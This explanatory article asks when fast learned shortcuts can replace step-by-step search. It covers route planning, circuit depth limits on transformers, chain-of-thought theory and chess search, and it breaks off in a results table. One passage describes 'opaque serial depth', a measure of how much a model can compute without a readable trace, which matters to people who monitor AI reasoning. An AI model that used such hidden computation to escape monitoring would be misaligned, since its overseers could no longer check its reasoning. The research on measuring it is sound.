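# Can fast pattern-based shortcuts replace step-by-step search in AI under tight time and compute limits?

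## What are shortcuts and search, and how can they be compared fairly?

Computer programs make decisions in two broad ways. A program can take a shortcut, turning a problem into an answer almost at once with patterns from its training or a rule that a programmer wrote, as an email filter does when it marks a message as spam. It can also search, working through possibilities one after another and using each result to determine what to examine next, as a chess engine does when it examines millions of positions before it moves. Many systems combine the two, and have since the field began. *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026) traces the combination in game programs to a 1952 paper by Alan Turing, which paired a search function that looks ahead through possible moves with an evaluation function that gives a position a numerical score.

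Working through possibilities takes time, computing power and energy, and any of these can run short. A delivery firm may have ten seconds to replan a route after a cancellation, and a phone has limited battery power. So it matters how much of the slow work a fast answer can replace. People who argue about this often use the same words to mean different things, so the terms need careful definition.

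A shortcut is a fast procedure, learned or hand-written, that maps a problem to an answer without examining alternatives step by step. Search examines candidate steps or solutions in sequence, with later work depending on earlier results. It need not examine every candidate. A heuristic is a rule that usually gives a good answer, or points toward one, without a guarantee. An exact solver is an algorithm that, given enough time, finds a correct or best answer and can show that it is one.

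Discussions of "AI versus search" often fail to distinguish three kinds of program. A trained solver is a neural network trained on many instances of a problem so that it can answer new ones quickly. A classical heuristic is a hand-designed approximate algorithm that needs no training. An exact solver is slower than either on large problems, but its answer comes with a proof.

Classical heuristics and trained solvers can both use either shortcuts or search. The rule "go to the nearest city you have not yet visited" is a classical heuristic that works as a shortcut. Another classical heuristic, 2-opt, is a form of search. It takes a finished route, removes two of its links, reconnects the pieces the other way round if that makes the route shorter, and repeats until no such swap helps, though the final route may not be the shortest possible. A trained solver can produce one route and stop,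 or it can guide a longer search. To interpret a report that a trained solver "beat search", readers therefore need to know which program it beat.

### A round trip of twenty cities

The travelling salesman problem is to find the shortest round trip that visits each city on a list once, given the distances between them. With 20 cities and a fixed starting point, there are 19 choices for the next stop, 18 for the one after, and so on, which gives 19! orders. Each route has the same length in both directions, so there are 19!/2 different routes, about 6 × 10¹⁶. A computer that checked a billion routes a second would need about two years to check them all, and nearly 40 years if there were 21 cities.

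For 20 cities, the nearest-neighbour rule needs 190 distance checks, with 19 to choose the first stop, 18 to choose the second, and so on down to one. A person could do them by hand in an afternoon. On cities scattered at random over a plane, the rule's route is on average about 25% longer than the best one, because it skips out-of-the-way cities early on and has to make long trips back to them at the end. The mathematician Karl Menger pointed out in the 1930s that the rule does not in general give the shortest route, and for some arrangements of cities its route is much longer than the best one.

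In 1962 Richard Bellman and, independently, Michael Held and Richard Karp published a method that finds the best route without listing the routes. It rests on one observation. Suppose the shortest path that leaves home, passes through some set of cities and ends in Leeds arrives there from York. Then the part of it that ends in York must itself be the shortest way to do that part, because otherwise one could swap in a shorter one. So the algorithm works out shortest paths through small sets of cities, stores them, and builds longer paths on top. Write D(S, j) for the length of the shortest path from home that visits every city in the set S and ends at city j. Then:

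D(S, j) = the smallest value, over every other city k in S, of D(S without j, k) + distance(k, j)

If ten cities must come before Leeds, they can be visited in 3,628,800 orders, but the formula uses only ten additions, one for each city that could come immediately before Leeds. Once the table covers all 19 cities other than home, the algorithm adds the leg back home to each of 19 entries and picks the smallest total.

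MathWorld's *Held-Karp Algorithm* gives a running time proportional to n²2ⁿ for n cities, or roughly 4 × 10⁸ operations for 20 cities. This is a loose upper bound, since counting the additions one by one gives about 4.5 × 10⁷. Even at the higher figure, a machine that performs a billion operations a second finishes in under half a second, compared with two years for listing every route. The answer is still provably the best, so systematic search doesn't have to list every possibility.

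The method becomes impractical as cities are added. Each extra city a little more than doubles the work, so at 40 cities the same formula gives about 20 days, and the table of stored paths, which grows as n2ⁿ, would exceed the computer's memory well before 40 cities. The limit also depends on the hardware. In 1962, R. H. Gonzales used dynamic programming (the general name for this build-up from stored partial answers) on an IBM 1620 and got as far as 10 cities, according to a University of Waterloo chronology of the problem.

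Other exact methods go much further by using different structure in the problem. Cook's *In Pursuit of the Traveling Salesman* reprints a Newsweek story about three RAND Corporation mathematicians who sought the shortest tour of Washington, D.C., and a major city in each of the 48 states. Newsweek put the number of itineraries for 50 cities at 10⁶² and said no computer in existence could sort through them. The team instead found a good tour, then used linear programming, a technique for optimising a total under simple constraints, to compute a length that no tour could undercut. They tightened the constraints until this lower limit equalled the length of their tour, which proved that the tour was the shortest. In 2006, a later version of this approach solved a circuit-layout problem with 85,900 points, which took more than 136 years of processor time.

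### Terms for learned systems

A forward pass is one run of an input through the layers of a neural network. A standard network has a fixed number of layers, so a pass does about the same amount of work on easy and hard problems of the same size, which limits what a single pass can compute. Language models produce text in small pieces called tokens, and each new token takes another forward pass. A chain of thought is intermediate reasoning that a model writes before its answer. Each token in it becomes input to later passes, so the model can use the text as scratch paper and do more work on harder problems.

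*Measuring AI Reasoning* (Nwadike, Iklassov et al., 2026) treats this kind of reasoning as search, which it defines strictly. A procedure must move through intermediate states, and the states it has reached must determine both its next step and when it stops. A chain of thought that always ran for exactly five steps would not qualify. The Held–Karp algorithm would not qualify either, because it performs the same steps in the same order for any 20 cities. The broader sense of search, which only requires later work to build on earlier results, includes Held–Karp and is more useful for comparing methods under a budget.

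Game programs usually use learned shortcuts inside the search. A policy network proposes moves from a position, with a probability for each, so the search has fewer to consider. A value network estimates how good a position is, so the search doesn't have to play every line out to the end. Plaat recalls that generations of programmers, himself included, grew up with minimax, which looks ahead as far as it can and tries every move because a harmless-looking one may hide a deep attack. Monte Carlo tree search, introduced in 2006, samples moves and deliberately misses some, and it worked much better in the board game Go. The AI company DeepMind combined it with neural networks in AlphaGo, which beat the top professional Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016.

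Amortisation, a term borrowed from accounting, means doing computation once, in training, so that each later answer needs little. A trained solver saves compute overall only if it is used on enough problems to offset the compute used to train it.

Elo rates players so that the gap between two ratings predicts the average score per game, counting a win as one point and a draw as half. A player rated d points above an opponent should average 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)) points a game, so a lead of 100 predicts 64% of the points and a lead of 400 predicts 91%. Only the differences between ratings are meaningful, and a claim that search "adds 100 Elo" applies to the opponents and time limit used in the test.

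Drift is a change that makes the problems a system is used on differ from the ones its developers prepared it for. Researchers call test cases that differ in this way out-of-distribution. Drift occurs, for example, if a firm trains a route planner on 20 scattered towns and then expands to 200, or if roadworks turn half the streets one-way.

Tests can also mislead when their problems are too familiar. Nwadike and colleagues compare a model that has seen three school mathematics questions of a certain type with one that has seen 10,000. The first may still have to work out the next question, while the second may only need to complete a pattern. A correct answer looks the same in both cases, so a test meant to measure search can end up measuring a shortcut.

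### Fast and slow thinking

Much writing on this subject borrows "System 1" and "System 2" from psychology, where the labels describe human thinking. Modern versions of the idea go back to the 1970s and a puzzle by Peter Wason. Four cards show A, K, 3 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule "if a card has an A on one side, it has a 3 on the other". The correct choice is A and 7, because only an A paired with a number other than 3 breaks the rule. Fewer than one person in ten gets abstract versions of the task right, and the most common mistake is to pick A and 3, the cards the rule mentions. According to *Dual-process theories beyond cognitive psychology*, Wason and Jonathan Evans named this tendency "matching bias" and attributed it to automatic, unconscious processes.

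Other psychologists proposed similar splits under other names, including automatic and controlled, experiential and rational, and heuristic and systematic, which Evans (2008) compares in a table. The names that became standard, System 1 and System 2, came from Keith Stanovich and Richard West. Kahneman (2002), in his Nobel lecture *Maps of Bounded Rationality*, credits them and describes System 1 as fast, parallel, automatic and effortless, and System 2 as slow, serial, effortful and deliberately controlled. His best-known illustration is a puzzle from Shane Frederick. Someone pays $1.10 for a bat and a ball, with the bat priced a dollar above the ball, and the task is to work out the ball's price. Nearly everybody's first thought is 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Of the students Frederick asked, 50% at Princeton and 56% at the University of Michigan got it wrong. Kahneman took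 this as evidence that System 2 checks the output of System 1 only lightly.

The parallel with machines is only an analogy, and psychologists themselves have grown wary of the labels "System 1" and "System 2". In *Dual-Process Theories of Higher Cognition*, Evans and Stanovich (2013) returned to the older terms "Type 1" and "Type 2" processes, partly because the newer labels suggest exactly two systems in the brain when fast thinking comes from many. They defined Type 2 by its use of working memory and its capacity for hypothetical thinking. On their account, Type 1 processes are typically faster, but speed is not part of the definition. They also call it a fallacy that errors always come from fast thinking and right answers always come from slow thinking. Kahneman, too, described the ease with which thoughts come to mind as "a continuum, not a dichotomy", and noted that practice can make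 them come more easily, as when a chess master sees a board differently from a novice. Some critics go further and hold that a single kind of process explains all the data.

AI researchers do not use the labels consistently. Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, classes ordinary language models as System 2 because they generate text one token at a time, and reserves System 1 for networks that output a decision in one or a few passes. *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) instead treats ordinary language models as System 1, and the step-by-step reasoning of newer models as a move towards System 2. Both usages make sense given what each compares the models with, which suggests that the labels describe a comparison more than a property. Roitman calls the terms a "conceptual analogy", and *A Dual-Process Perspective on Nudge Susceptibility in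 LLM-Based GUI Agents* (2026) describes the parallel as "functional rather than mechanistic", meaning that it concerns how inputs relate to outputs. A chain of thought comes from the same network as a quick answer, run more times. Held–Karp is serial and rule-bound, like the processes Kahneman lists under System 2, but it solves a 20-city problem in less time than a person needs to look over the map.

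### What a fair test has to fix

In an invented example, a parcel firm is choosing between two route planners. Planner A is a trained solver that returns a route in 0.01 seconds. Its routes average 6% longer than the best possible, and extra time does not improve them. Planner B is a local search that starts from a crude route and keeps repairing it. After t seconds, its routes average 24/(1 + t) percent longer than the best possible.

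| Time allowed | Planner A: excess length | Planner B: excess length | Shorter routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 seconds | 6% | 21.8% | A |
| 1 second | 6% | 12% | A |
| 3 seconds | 6% | 6% | tie |
| 11 seconds | 6% | 2% | B |
| 59 seconds | 6% | 0.4% | B |

Learning would beat search in a test at one second but lose in a test at eleven seconds, and both results would be correct. A comparison at a single time budget shows only which method wins at that budget, so a good study plots performance across a range of budgets.

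The unit of the budget also matters. Seconds depend on the machine, so timing a neural network on a graphics processor against a search on one ordinary processor core compares the hardware as much as the methods. Chess programmers sometimes count positions examined, but evaluating a position with a large network can take far more computation than evaluating it with a hand-written formula. Token counts can also mislead, since a language model that writes a hundred chains of thought in parallel may take little longer than one that writes a single chain, while using roughly a hundred times the computation. Energy is often the fairest measure and the hardest to get. Roitman puts specialised one-pass models at 10–70 milliseconds per decision and language models at half a second to five seconds, with a cost gap of 40 to 400 times, and adds that these gaps shift with model size, input length, hardware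 and how the operator runs the system.

The route quality the firm needs can decide the choice between A and B regardless of speed. If the firm accepts routes up to 10% too long, A is about 140 times as fast, since B takes 1.4 seconds to find one that good. If it needs routes at most 5% too long, A never meets the requirement, and B takes 3.8 seconds.

A fair comparison also counts training time. Suppose A took 100 hours of computing to train and saves three seconds a route. Those hours are negligible for a company that plans millions of routes, but a firm that plans ten a day would need more than thirty years to recover them. Researchers also spent years inventing and tuning hand-designed methods, though comparisons rarely include that time.

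Weak baselines probably mislead readers more often than any of this. If a better programmer rewrites B to run ten times as fast, the tie moves from 3 seconds to 0.3, and A loses most of its advantage without having changed. Roitman's guide gives an example. He calculates that estimating the probability that a language model will answer yes to a yes-or-no question takes 97 tries for a precision of ten percentage points and 9,604 for one point. Assuming that each try costs 50 times as much as a single pass of a small specialised model, he gets cost ratios from about 4,800 to about 480,000. The arithmetic is correct, but if the model answers in one word, a single forward pass already gives the probability of "yes" as that word. Roitman objects that such probabilities are badly calibrated, meaning that they don't match how often the answer is right. That is a fair complaint, but repeated sampling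 would converge on the same badly calibrated number. With the single forward pass as the baseline, the ratio falls to roughly 50.

Last, a score can be an average or a guarantee. If A's 6% average includes one route in fifty that is 40% too long, a firm that cares about its monthly fuel bill can ignore the long routes. But a firm that has promised every driver a finish by six o'clock can't, and it might prefer a planner with a worse average and a guaranteed upper limit on route length. The Christofides algorithm, from 1976, always returns a route at most 1.5 times the length of the best one, provided that a detour through a third city is never shorter than going direct. The 2-opt method has no such guarantee, but on cities in a plane its routes are on average about 5% shorter than those of Christofides.

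## What can a single fast pass not compute?

A transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, updates every token of a long document in parallel, and a mechanism called attention lets each token draw on information from others. But its layers run in order, so layer 12 can't start until layer 11 has finished, and a network with 40 layers can't add more for a harder input. The longest chain of computing steps in which each must wait for the one before is called serial depth. A single pass does a lot of parallel work but has little serial depth, so it is weak on problems whose steps depend on one another.

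### Following a chain of links

Suppose each locker in a numbered row holds a slip with a locker number on it. A player opens locker 1, goes to the locker named on its slip, and keeps going until they have followed k slips. Nobody can know which locker is fourth before opening the third, so the player must make the k lookups in sequence.

A crowd of assistants can use a different method. One assistant stands at each locker, and in the first round they all look up where the target of their own slip points. Together they now have a table of two-link jumps. Composing that table with itself gives four-link jumps, and composing the result with itself gives eight-link jumps:

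| Starting locker | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| After 1 link (the slips) | 4 | 7 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 |
| After 2 links | 6 | 5 | 4 | 8 | 7 | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| After 4 links | 3 | 7 | 8 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| After 8 links | 8 | 5 | 6 | 3 | 7 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

The assistants find in three rounds that eight links from locker 1 lead to locker 8. For other distances, they combine jumps from the tables, so they cover 13 links with jumps of 8, 4 and 1. Following k links therefore takes about log₂(k) rounds, or about 10 for a thousand links and 20 for a million.

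The assistants save time by making more lookups in total, 24 instead of the player's 8. With a million lockers and 1,024 links, they make about ten million lookups instead of the player's 1,024. That can be worthwhile for a firm with idle processors and a tight deadline, but not for a phone with a low battery.

Attention suits the assistants' method because, if each token stands for a locker, one layer can let every token read the token it points to, which is one round of doubling. A wide enough network with 20 such layers could in principle follow a million links. In text generators, each token can read only earlier tokens, so the prompt would need several copies of the table.

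### Circuits and their depth

Theorists use circuits to make these ideas exact. A circuit is a diagram of simple gates, such as AND, OR and NOT, wired so that no signal loops back. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest path from an input to the output. With one processor per gate, depth is roughly the time the computation takes, and adding more processors would not shorten it.

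A circuit accepts inputs of only one length, so theorists study families with one circuit for each input length n and ask how size and depth grow with n. In the classes below, size grows no faster than a polynomial such as n² or n³, which rules out storing every answer in a lookup table. A table for all 300-bit inputs would need about 2 × 10⁹⁰ entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

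| Class | What it allows | Example of a problem in it |
|---|---|---|
| AC0 | A fixed depth for all n, with AND, OR and NOT gates that take any number of inputs | Adding two long numbers |
| TC0 | The same, plus majority gates, which output 1 when more than half their inputs are 1 | Checking whether a string has an odd number of 1s |
| NC1 | Two-input gates, with depth proportional to log n | Working out the result of a long series of shuffles of five cards |
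| P | Everything an ordinary computer can solve in a polynomial number of steps | Finding the best plan when chance affects the outcome |

Each class contains the ones above it. Parity, the odd-or-even problem in the second row, shows how much a fixed depth can do. A person would go through the string keeping track of "odd so far" or "even so far", but a TC0 circuit can count the 1s in parallel. For five bits, one layer of gates tests simultaneously whether the string has at least one 1, at least two, and so on up to five. (A majority gate becomes an "at least three" gate if some spare inputs are fixed at 0 or 1.) The string has exactly three 1s if the "at least three" gate is on and the "at least four" gate is off. The next gates check for exactly one, exactly three and exactly five, and a final OR gate combines them. A string of five million bits needs more gates but the same depth.

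### What written steps add

*On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) surveys where transformers fall among these classes. The standard proof replaces each operation in a layer with a small circuit of fixed depth, so a transformer with a fixed number of layers becomes a circuit of fixed depth.

The gates needed depend on precision, the number of bits the network uses for each number. If precision stays constant as the input length n grows, a single pass stays within AC0. The usual assumption is that precision grows in proportion to log n, roughly the number of bits needed to give every position its own label (20 bits for a million tokens). Attention can then average numbers over the whole input, which takes majority gates, and a single pass stays within TC0. This limit is tight if the network's internal vectors may grow polynomially with n, because transformers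 with this precision can then compute everything in TC0. Unlimited precision would break the limit, but no real hardware has it.

Written reasoning lifts the limit because each new token adds another forward pass, but the gain depends on how much the model writes. Kolaitis and Sengupta report that about log n tokens of reasoning leave a transformer within TC0. With a number of tokens proportional to n, a transformer with a simplified form of attention can compute anything that takes linear time. With polynomially many tokens, it can solve exactly the problems in P.

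In the proof of that last result, the transformer imitates a Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. Each token records one step of the machine, including the symbol it wrote and whether it moved left or right. To take the next step, the transformer adds up all the recorded moves to work out which cell the machine is on, finds the last time the machine was on that cell, and reads the symbol it left there. Each of these is a parallel operation over the text so far, so a few layers are enough for one step, and the transformer carries out the steps in order by writing one token after another.

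Extra tokens without content don't have this effect. *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity* (Svete, Merrill and colleagues, 2026) studies transformers whose input ends in filler symbols such as dots. Filler gives the network more room for parallel work, and with enough of it and growing precision, the network can solve exactly the problems in TC0.

All these results describe what some setting of a network's weights could compute. Training may not find that setting.

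### Problems with and without shortcuts

Training does find shortcuts for some problems that look sequential. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed number of states that reads symbols one at a time and updates its state after each. A turnstile is one, with the states "locked" and "unlocked", and so is the person checking parity. Each symbol acts as a small table that maps old states to new ones, and neighbouring tables combine in pairs, as the locker tables did. A thousand symbols take ten rounds and only 999 combinations, because the number of tables roughly halves each round.

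Liu, Ash and colleagues, in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (2023), proved that a transformer whose depth grows with the logarithm of the input length can simulate any finite automaton in this way. For many automata, including the one for parity, a fixed depth is enough. They also found that ordinary training on a range of automata produced such shortcuts, although the learned versions were brittle on inputs unlike the training data.

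The five-card shuffles in the table above are also an automaton, but theorists doubt that they have a fixed-depth shortcut. *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) lists problems of this type, which compose elements of "non-solvable" groups, as candidates for separating TC0 from NC1. The pairwise method still works for the shuffles, so they have a shortcut whose depth grows slowly.

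Planning seems to be even harder to do in a single pass. In a Markov decision process, a planner trying to get the best average result repeatedly picks an action, and chance decides what follows each time. Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis showed in 1987 that this problem is among the hardest in P. Under widely believed conjectures, no circuit of polynomial size and logarithmic depth solves it. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah infer from this, in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (2026), that a network of limited depth would struggle to do much planning in one pass.

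### Which limits are proved

Merrick Furst, James Saxe and Michael Sipser proved in 1984 that parity, which is in TC0, is not in AC0. A transformer with constant precision and a fixed number of layers therefore cannot compute parity in one pass for strings of every length.

Whether TC0 equals P is still an open question, according to Kolaitis and Sengupta, writing in August 2026. If the two were equal, fixed-depth circuits could solve every problem in P, and the theoretical case for written reasoning would largely collapse. Almost no one expects this, but researchers are far from ruling it out. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) notes that there are no explicit lower bounds against TC0 circuits deeper than a small constant. As of October 2026, according to *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (2026), nobody had shown for any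 explicit function that logarithmic-depth circuits need more than a constant number of gates per input bit. Proving that NC1 differs from P would require a far stronger result.

This remained true after a breakthrough in November 2026, when Anthropic released a computer-checked proof that VP ≠ VNP. The proof shows that circuits that only add and multiply need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a sum over every way of picking one entry from each row and column of a grid. The result does not carry over to ordinary circuits, because they can manipulate the bits of their inputs in any way. According to the Computational Complexity blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), it is still unknown whether ordinary computers can solve counting problems as hard as the permanent in polynomial time.

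Lijie Chen, Binghui Peng and Hongxun Wu proved in 2024, without relying on any unproven conjecture, that a text-generating transformer with L layers cannot compose L functions in sequence if its bandwidth is at most n^(2^(−4L)), where n is the prompt length. Bandwidth here is the number of attention heads times the size of each head times the bits of precision. In *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, Kurtulush (2026) applied the theorem to real models and found that, for a 28-layer model with a bandwidth of 57,344, it guarantees failure only for prompts of at least 10^(10^34) tokens. The theorem therefore does not establish whether such a model would fail on prompts of any practical length.

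### How deep real models are

Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah of Google DeepMind offer a way to measure how much a particular model can work out without leaving a readable trace. This matters because people who monitor AI systems often rely on reading the chain of thought. Their measure, opaque serial depth, is the length of the longest computation a system can do between points that people can interpret, such as written tokens. A simple operation on one or two numbers counts as one step. Adding up 1,024 numbers takes ten steps, because many pairs can be added at the same time.

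The calculated depth of Google's Gemma 3 models at their maximum input length is 4,490 steps for the version with 1 billion parameters, 6,206 for 4 billion, 8,754 for 12 billion and 11,662 for 27 billion. Input length barely affects depth. For the largest model, depth is 11,322 + 20 log₂(T), where T is the number of tokens, so doubling the text adds only 20 steps. These figures are upper limits, because another circuit might compute the same function with less depth.

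They also measured a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token. Their automatic calculator gave it a depth of 4,096 steps, against 11,268 for the 12-billion-parameter Gemma, although the two models use similar numbers of parameters per token. They conclude that the mixture-of-experts design probably reduces depth. But part of the gap comes from the number of layers, which is 28 in their test model and 48 in that Gemma model.

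Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, counts differently. It allows a step to be any function of two 32-bit numbers, which lets several operations merge into one, and gets 1,954 steps for the smallest Gemma instead of 4,490. Numbers from the two methods are therefore not comparable. For a standard transformer, Redwood's approximate formula is:

depth = layers × (4 log₂(width) + log₂(input length) + 17)

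Width is the length of the vector that represents each token. A 60-layer model with a width of 4,096 and a million-token input comes to 60 × (48 + 20 + 17) = 5,100 steps. Redwood found no open model with written reasoning above 17,000 steps, and expects depth in this style of model to double only every three or four years. OpenAI's chief scientist has said that the depth of the company's current frontier models is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

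A model can have a large depth without doing useful reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Pro scores high on Redwood's measure of depth mainly because of a normalisation routine that adds about 12,200 steps across its 61 layers. Each use of the routine handles only 16 numbers and involves nothing the model learned, and Redwood treats the high score as a flaw in its definition.

### Looping and hidden reasoning

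Some newer designs add depth without writing text. A looped transformer runs the same layers several times before it produces a token. A latent-reasoning model, such as Meta's Coconut, feeds its internal state back into its first layer instead of a written word. On Redwood's measure, running the whole pass twice doubles the depth, which equals several years of growth in ordinary models. A thousand latent steps would multiply the depth by a thousand, taking the 60-layer example from 5,100 steps to about 5 million.

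Recurrent networks pass a hidden state from each token to the next, so they can also become very deep as the text gets longer. But some, such as the widely used Mamba, usually run one token at a time and have an equivalent parallel calculation whose depth grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. Redwood therefore rates Mamba's depth only moderately above a transformer's.

In *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, Xu and Sato (2026) show that, for a calculation drawn as a circuit, a looped or latent model can finish in a number of iterations proportional to the circuit's depth, while a chain of thought takes a number of tokens proportional to the circuit's size. In the locker problem with 1,024 links, a looped model could double the table in ten iterations, while a model that writes out its reasoning would list 1,024 lockers. The looped model must be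 large enough to hold the whole table, so the tradeoff between time and total work is the same as it was for the assistants.

Written reasoning also benefits from randomness, because a model picks each token partly at random. Xu and Sato show that this lets a chain of thought estimate some quantities that are too hard to count exactly, such as the number of ways to colour a network under given rules. Under standard conjectures, a deterministic looped model can't do this in general.

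### A test on five benchmarks

In August 2026 Kurtulush published a test of whether serial depth predicts which tasks gain from written reasoning. The test covered three models from 2024, two from Alibaba's Qwen family and one from Meta's Llama family. Each model answered 800 questions from each of four benchmarks, plus all 164 programming problems in a fifth. In one condition the model had to answer directly, within 32 tokens on most benchmarks, 64 on competition mathematics and 256 on programming. In the other it could reason for up to 2,048 tokens.

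The table gives the percentage of correct answers, first direct and then with reasoning.

| Benchmark | Qwen 7B | Llama 8B | Qwen 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 23.1 → 91.1 | 13.8 → 73.6 | 39.9 → 93.8 |
| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.8 → 84.3 | 4.7 → 63.3 | 31.9 → 87.3 |
| MMLU (knowledge questions) | 74.1 → 78.7 | 68.8 → 71.3 | 82.0 → 84.4 |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5 → 90.5 | 82.2 → 85.5 | 94.5 → 95.2 |
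| HumanEval (programming) | 74.4 → 45.7 | 51.8 → 61.0 | 62.2 → 85.4 |

Written reasoning raised accuracy by 54 to 68 percentage points on mathematics and by less than 5 on the two question-answering benchmarks. The gain also varied within the benchmark of school problems. Without written reasoning, the largest model got 53.8% right on problems that take two or three calculations, about the same as on one-step problems. That fell to 18.0% with four to six calculations and 7.1% with seven or more, though the last group has only 14 problems. With written reasoning, the model stayed above 91% throughout. The gap remained when Kurtulush used versions of the school problems with new names and numbers, so memorised answers don't explain it.

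The programming results are harder to interpret. Written reasoning lowered the smallest model's score by 28.7 points, and Kurtulush doesn't explain why. The direct-answer condition isn't close to a single pass, because a model writing 256 tokens of code is also working in steps. The paper's breakdown of programming scores by depth isn't usable, because its direct-answer figures add up to a 15.9% score that Kurtulush withdraws in the appendix as a scoring error.

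Kurtulush had also predicted that written reasoning would hurt on shallow tasks, but it didn't. A bigger problem is that depth may not be what causes the gains. A model that writes more also uses more computation, and Kurtulush accepts that this explanation fits the results equally well. The paper also matches benchmarks to complexity classes loosely. It calls school mathematics "P-complete", meaning among the hardest problems in P, but a chain of steps like "add 5, then double it" can be combined in pairs, just as the locker tables can. The experiment is therefore good evidence that small models answering directly fail on long chains of calculation, but weak evidence about circuit classes. Researchers have since measured how much newer frontier models can do without writing their reasoning.

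Kurtulush's paper also makes a common mistake in this literature by describing transformers as provably unable to compute parity "regardless of scale", although its own table places a version of parity in TC0. Yuan, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers*, list parity and majority as beyond finite-precision models and write that fixed-depth transformers cannot do multi-digit addition. The parity and majority results hold for restricted models, such as those with constant precision. The reference article *TC (complexity)* places both problems in TC0, and the counting circuit above shows why parity is in that class. Adding two numbers is easier still and is in AC0. A transformer may fail to learn these tasks or fail on inputs longer than those it trained on, but depth theory does not rule out computing them.

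### Typical cases

The theorems also concern exact answers on every input, which is more than most users need. On tasks with exact rules, Yuan and colleagues expect transformers to get many answers exactly right and a few disastrously wrong.

Suppose we replace the lockers with a company's staff list, where each person's entry names their manager and the chief executive's entry names the chief executive. Following ten links takes ten lookups, each depending on the one before, but in most companies the answer is "the chief executive" whoever you start with. A network that has seen a few such lists can answer at once and will usually be right. It will be wrong about a junior clerk in a company with twelve layers of management.

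Majority is also easy in typical cases. If 60% of a million votes are for one side, a sample of 101 votes picks the winner about 98% of the time. The sample becomes unreliable only when the vote is close.

Some problems are hard even to approximate, though. Someone who has read all but one bit of a random million-bit string still has only a 50% chance of guessing its parity. Johan Håstad showed in the 1980s that AC0 circuits of polynomial size do barely better than a coin toss at computing parity on long random strings, so the typical case is about as hard for them as the worst.

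## How much does search add to a strong chess network?

The same chess network can choose moves by itself or guide a search, so the gap between its two ratings after a few hundred games each way shows how much search adds. Rare errors can also decide games, because a network that finds a good move in most positions can still lose by playing a single bad one.

### How the search uses a network

Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of positions that starts from the one on the board. The policy network's move probabilities guide it, and the value network scores each new position from +1 (a certain win) to −1 (a certain loss). In most modern programs, one network produces both outputs. The program repeats a short cycle, called a simulation, hundreds or thousands of times:

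1. From the current position, follow the move with the highest score (the formula is below), then the highest-scoring reply, and so on, until the path reaches a position that is not yet in the tree.
2. Run the network once on that position to get its value and the probabilities of the moves available there.
3. Carry the value back along the path, reversing its sign at each move because the players take turns, and update the average value of every move on the way.
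4. Add one to the visit count of each of those moves.

When the budget runs out, the program plays the move with the most visits.

The usual scoring rule is PUCT, a "predictor-guided" rule that balances moves that have done well so far against moves the search has hardly tried. Braun (2026), in *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess*, uses this version:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × P(a) × √N / (1 + N(a))

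Q(a) is the average value found so far for move a, P(a) is the policy network's probability for that move, and N(a) is the number of times the search has visited it. N is the total number of visits to the position, with a minimum of 1, and Braun sets the constant c to 1.5. The second term is a bonus that shrinks each time the search visits the move and grows slowly while it visits other moves.

Braun describes a case in which the network's first choice wins a pawn but allows a dangerous reply. In an example with invented numbers, the network gives this move, A, a probability of 0.6 and gives two other moves, B and C, probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1. For simplicity, a move with no visits has an average value of 0 here, although Braun's program starts it somewhat below the value of the current position.

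| Simulation | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Move tried | Value found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.15 | A | −0.6 |
| 3 | 0.22 | 0.64 | 0.21 | B | +0.1 |
| 4 | 0.32 | 0.49 | 0.26 | B | +0.3 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 | B | +0.2 |
| 6 | 0.47 | 0.45 | 0.34 | A | |

The second simulation goes one move deeper, reaches the dangerous reply, and lowers A's average to −0.2. After five simulations, B has three visits and A has two, so the program would play B, while the policy network alone would have played A. The sixth simulation returns to A because B's bonus has shrunk.

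The search still misses some of the moves that the network misses. If the policy network gives the winning move a probability of 0.1%, and the leading move keeps an average value of +0.2 and takes nearly all the visits, the formula doesn't select the winning move until about the 20,000th simulation. Each simulation also needs roughly one forward pass, and the search can't choose its path until the earlier simulations have finished. Running these passes in sequence gives the program much more serial depth than a single pass, but it also takes much more time.

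### A network trained on Stockfish's judgements

In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* (2024), Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested how much of a search-based chess engine's judgement a network could learn. They took 10 million games from the website Lichess and had Stockfish 16, the strongest engine at the time, evaluate every legal move in every position for 0.05 seconds. The resulting dataset, ChessBench, contains 15.3 billion move values and took about 8,864 days of engine time to produce.

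Stockfish measures an advantage in hundredths of a pawn. The team converted this into a winning chance with the formula 100/(1 + e^(−0.00368 × advantage)), which gives 59% for a one-pawn lead. They divided the 0–100% range into 128 bins and trained transformers to predict the right bin from a position and a move. The largest model had 270 million parameters and 16 layers. Only 1.33% of the positions in the test puzzles appeared in the training data, so it could not have relied on memory to solve them.

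A tournament followed, with 400 games between each pair of players. The players included AlphaZero, DeepMind's program that learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source project built on the same method.

| Player | Search during play | Rating | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero, policy network | none | 1777 | 56.1% |
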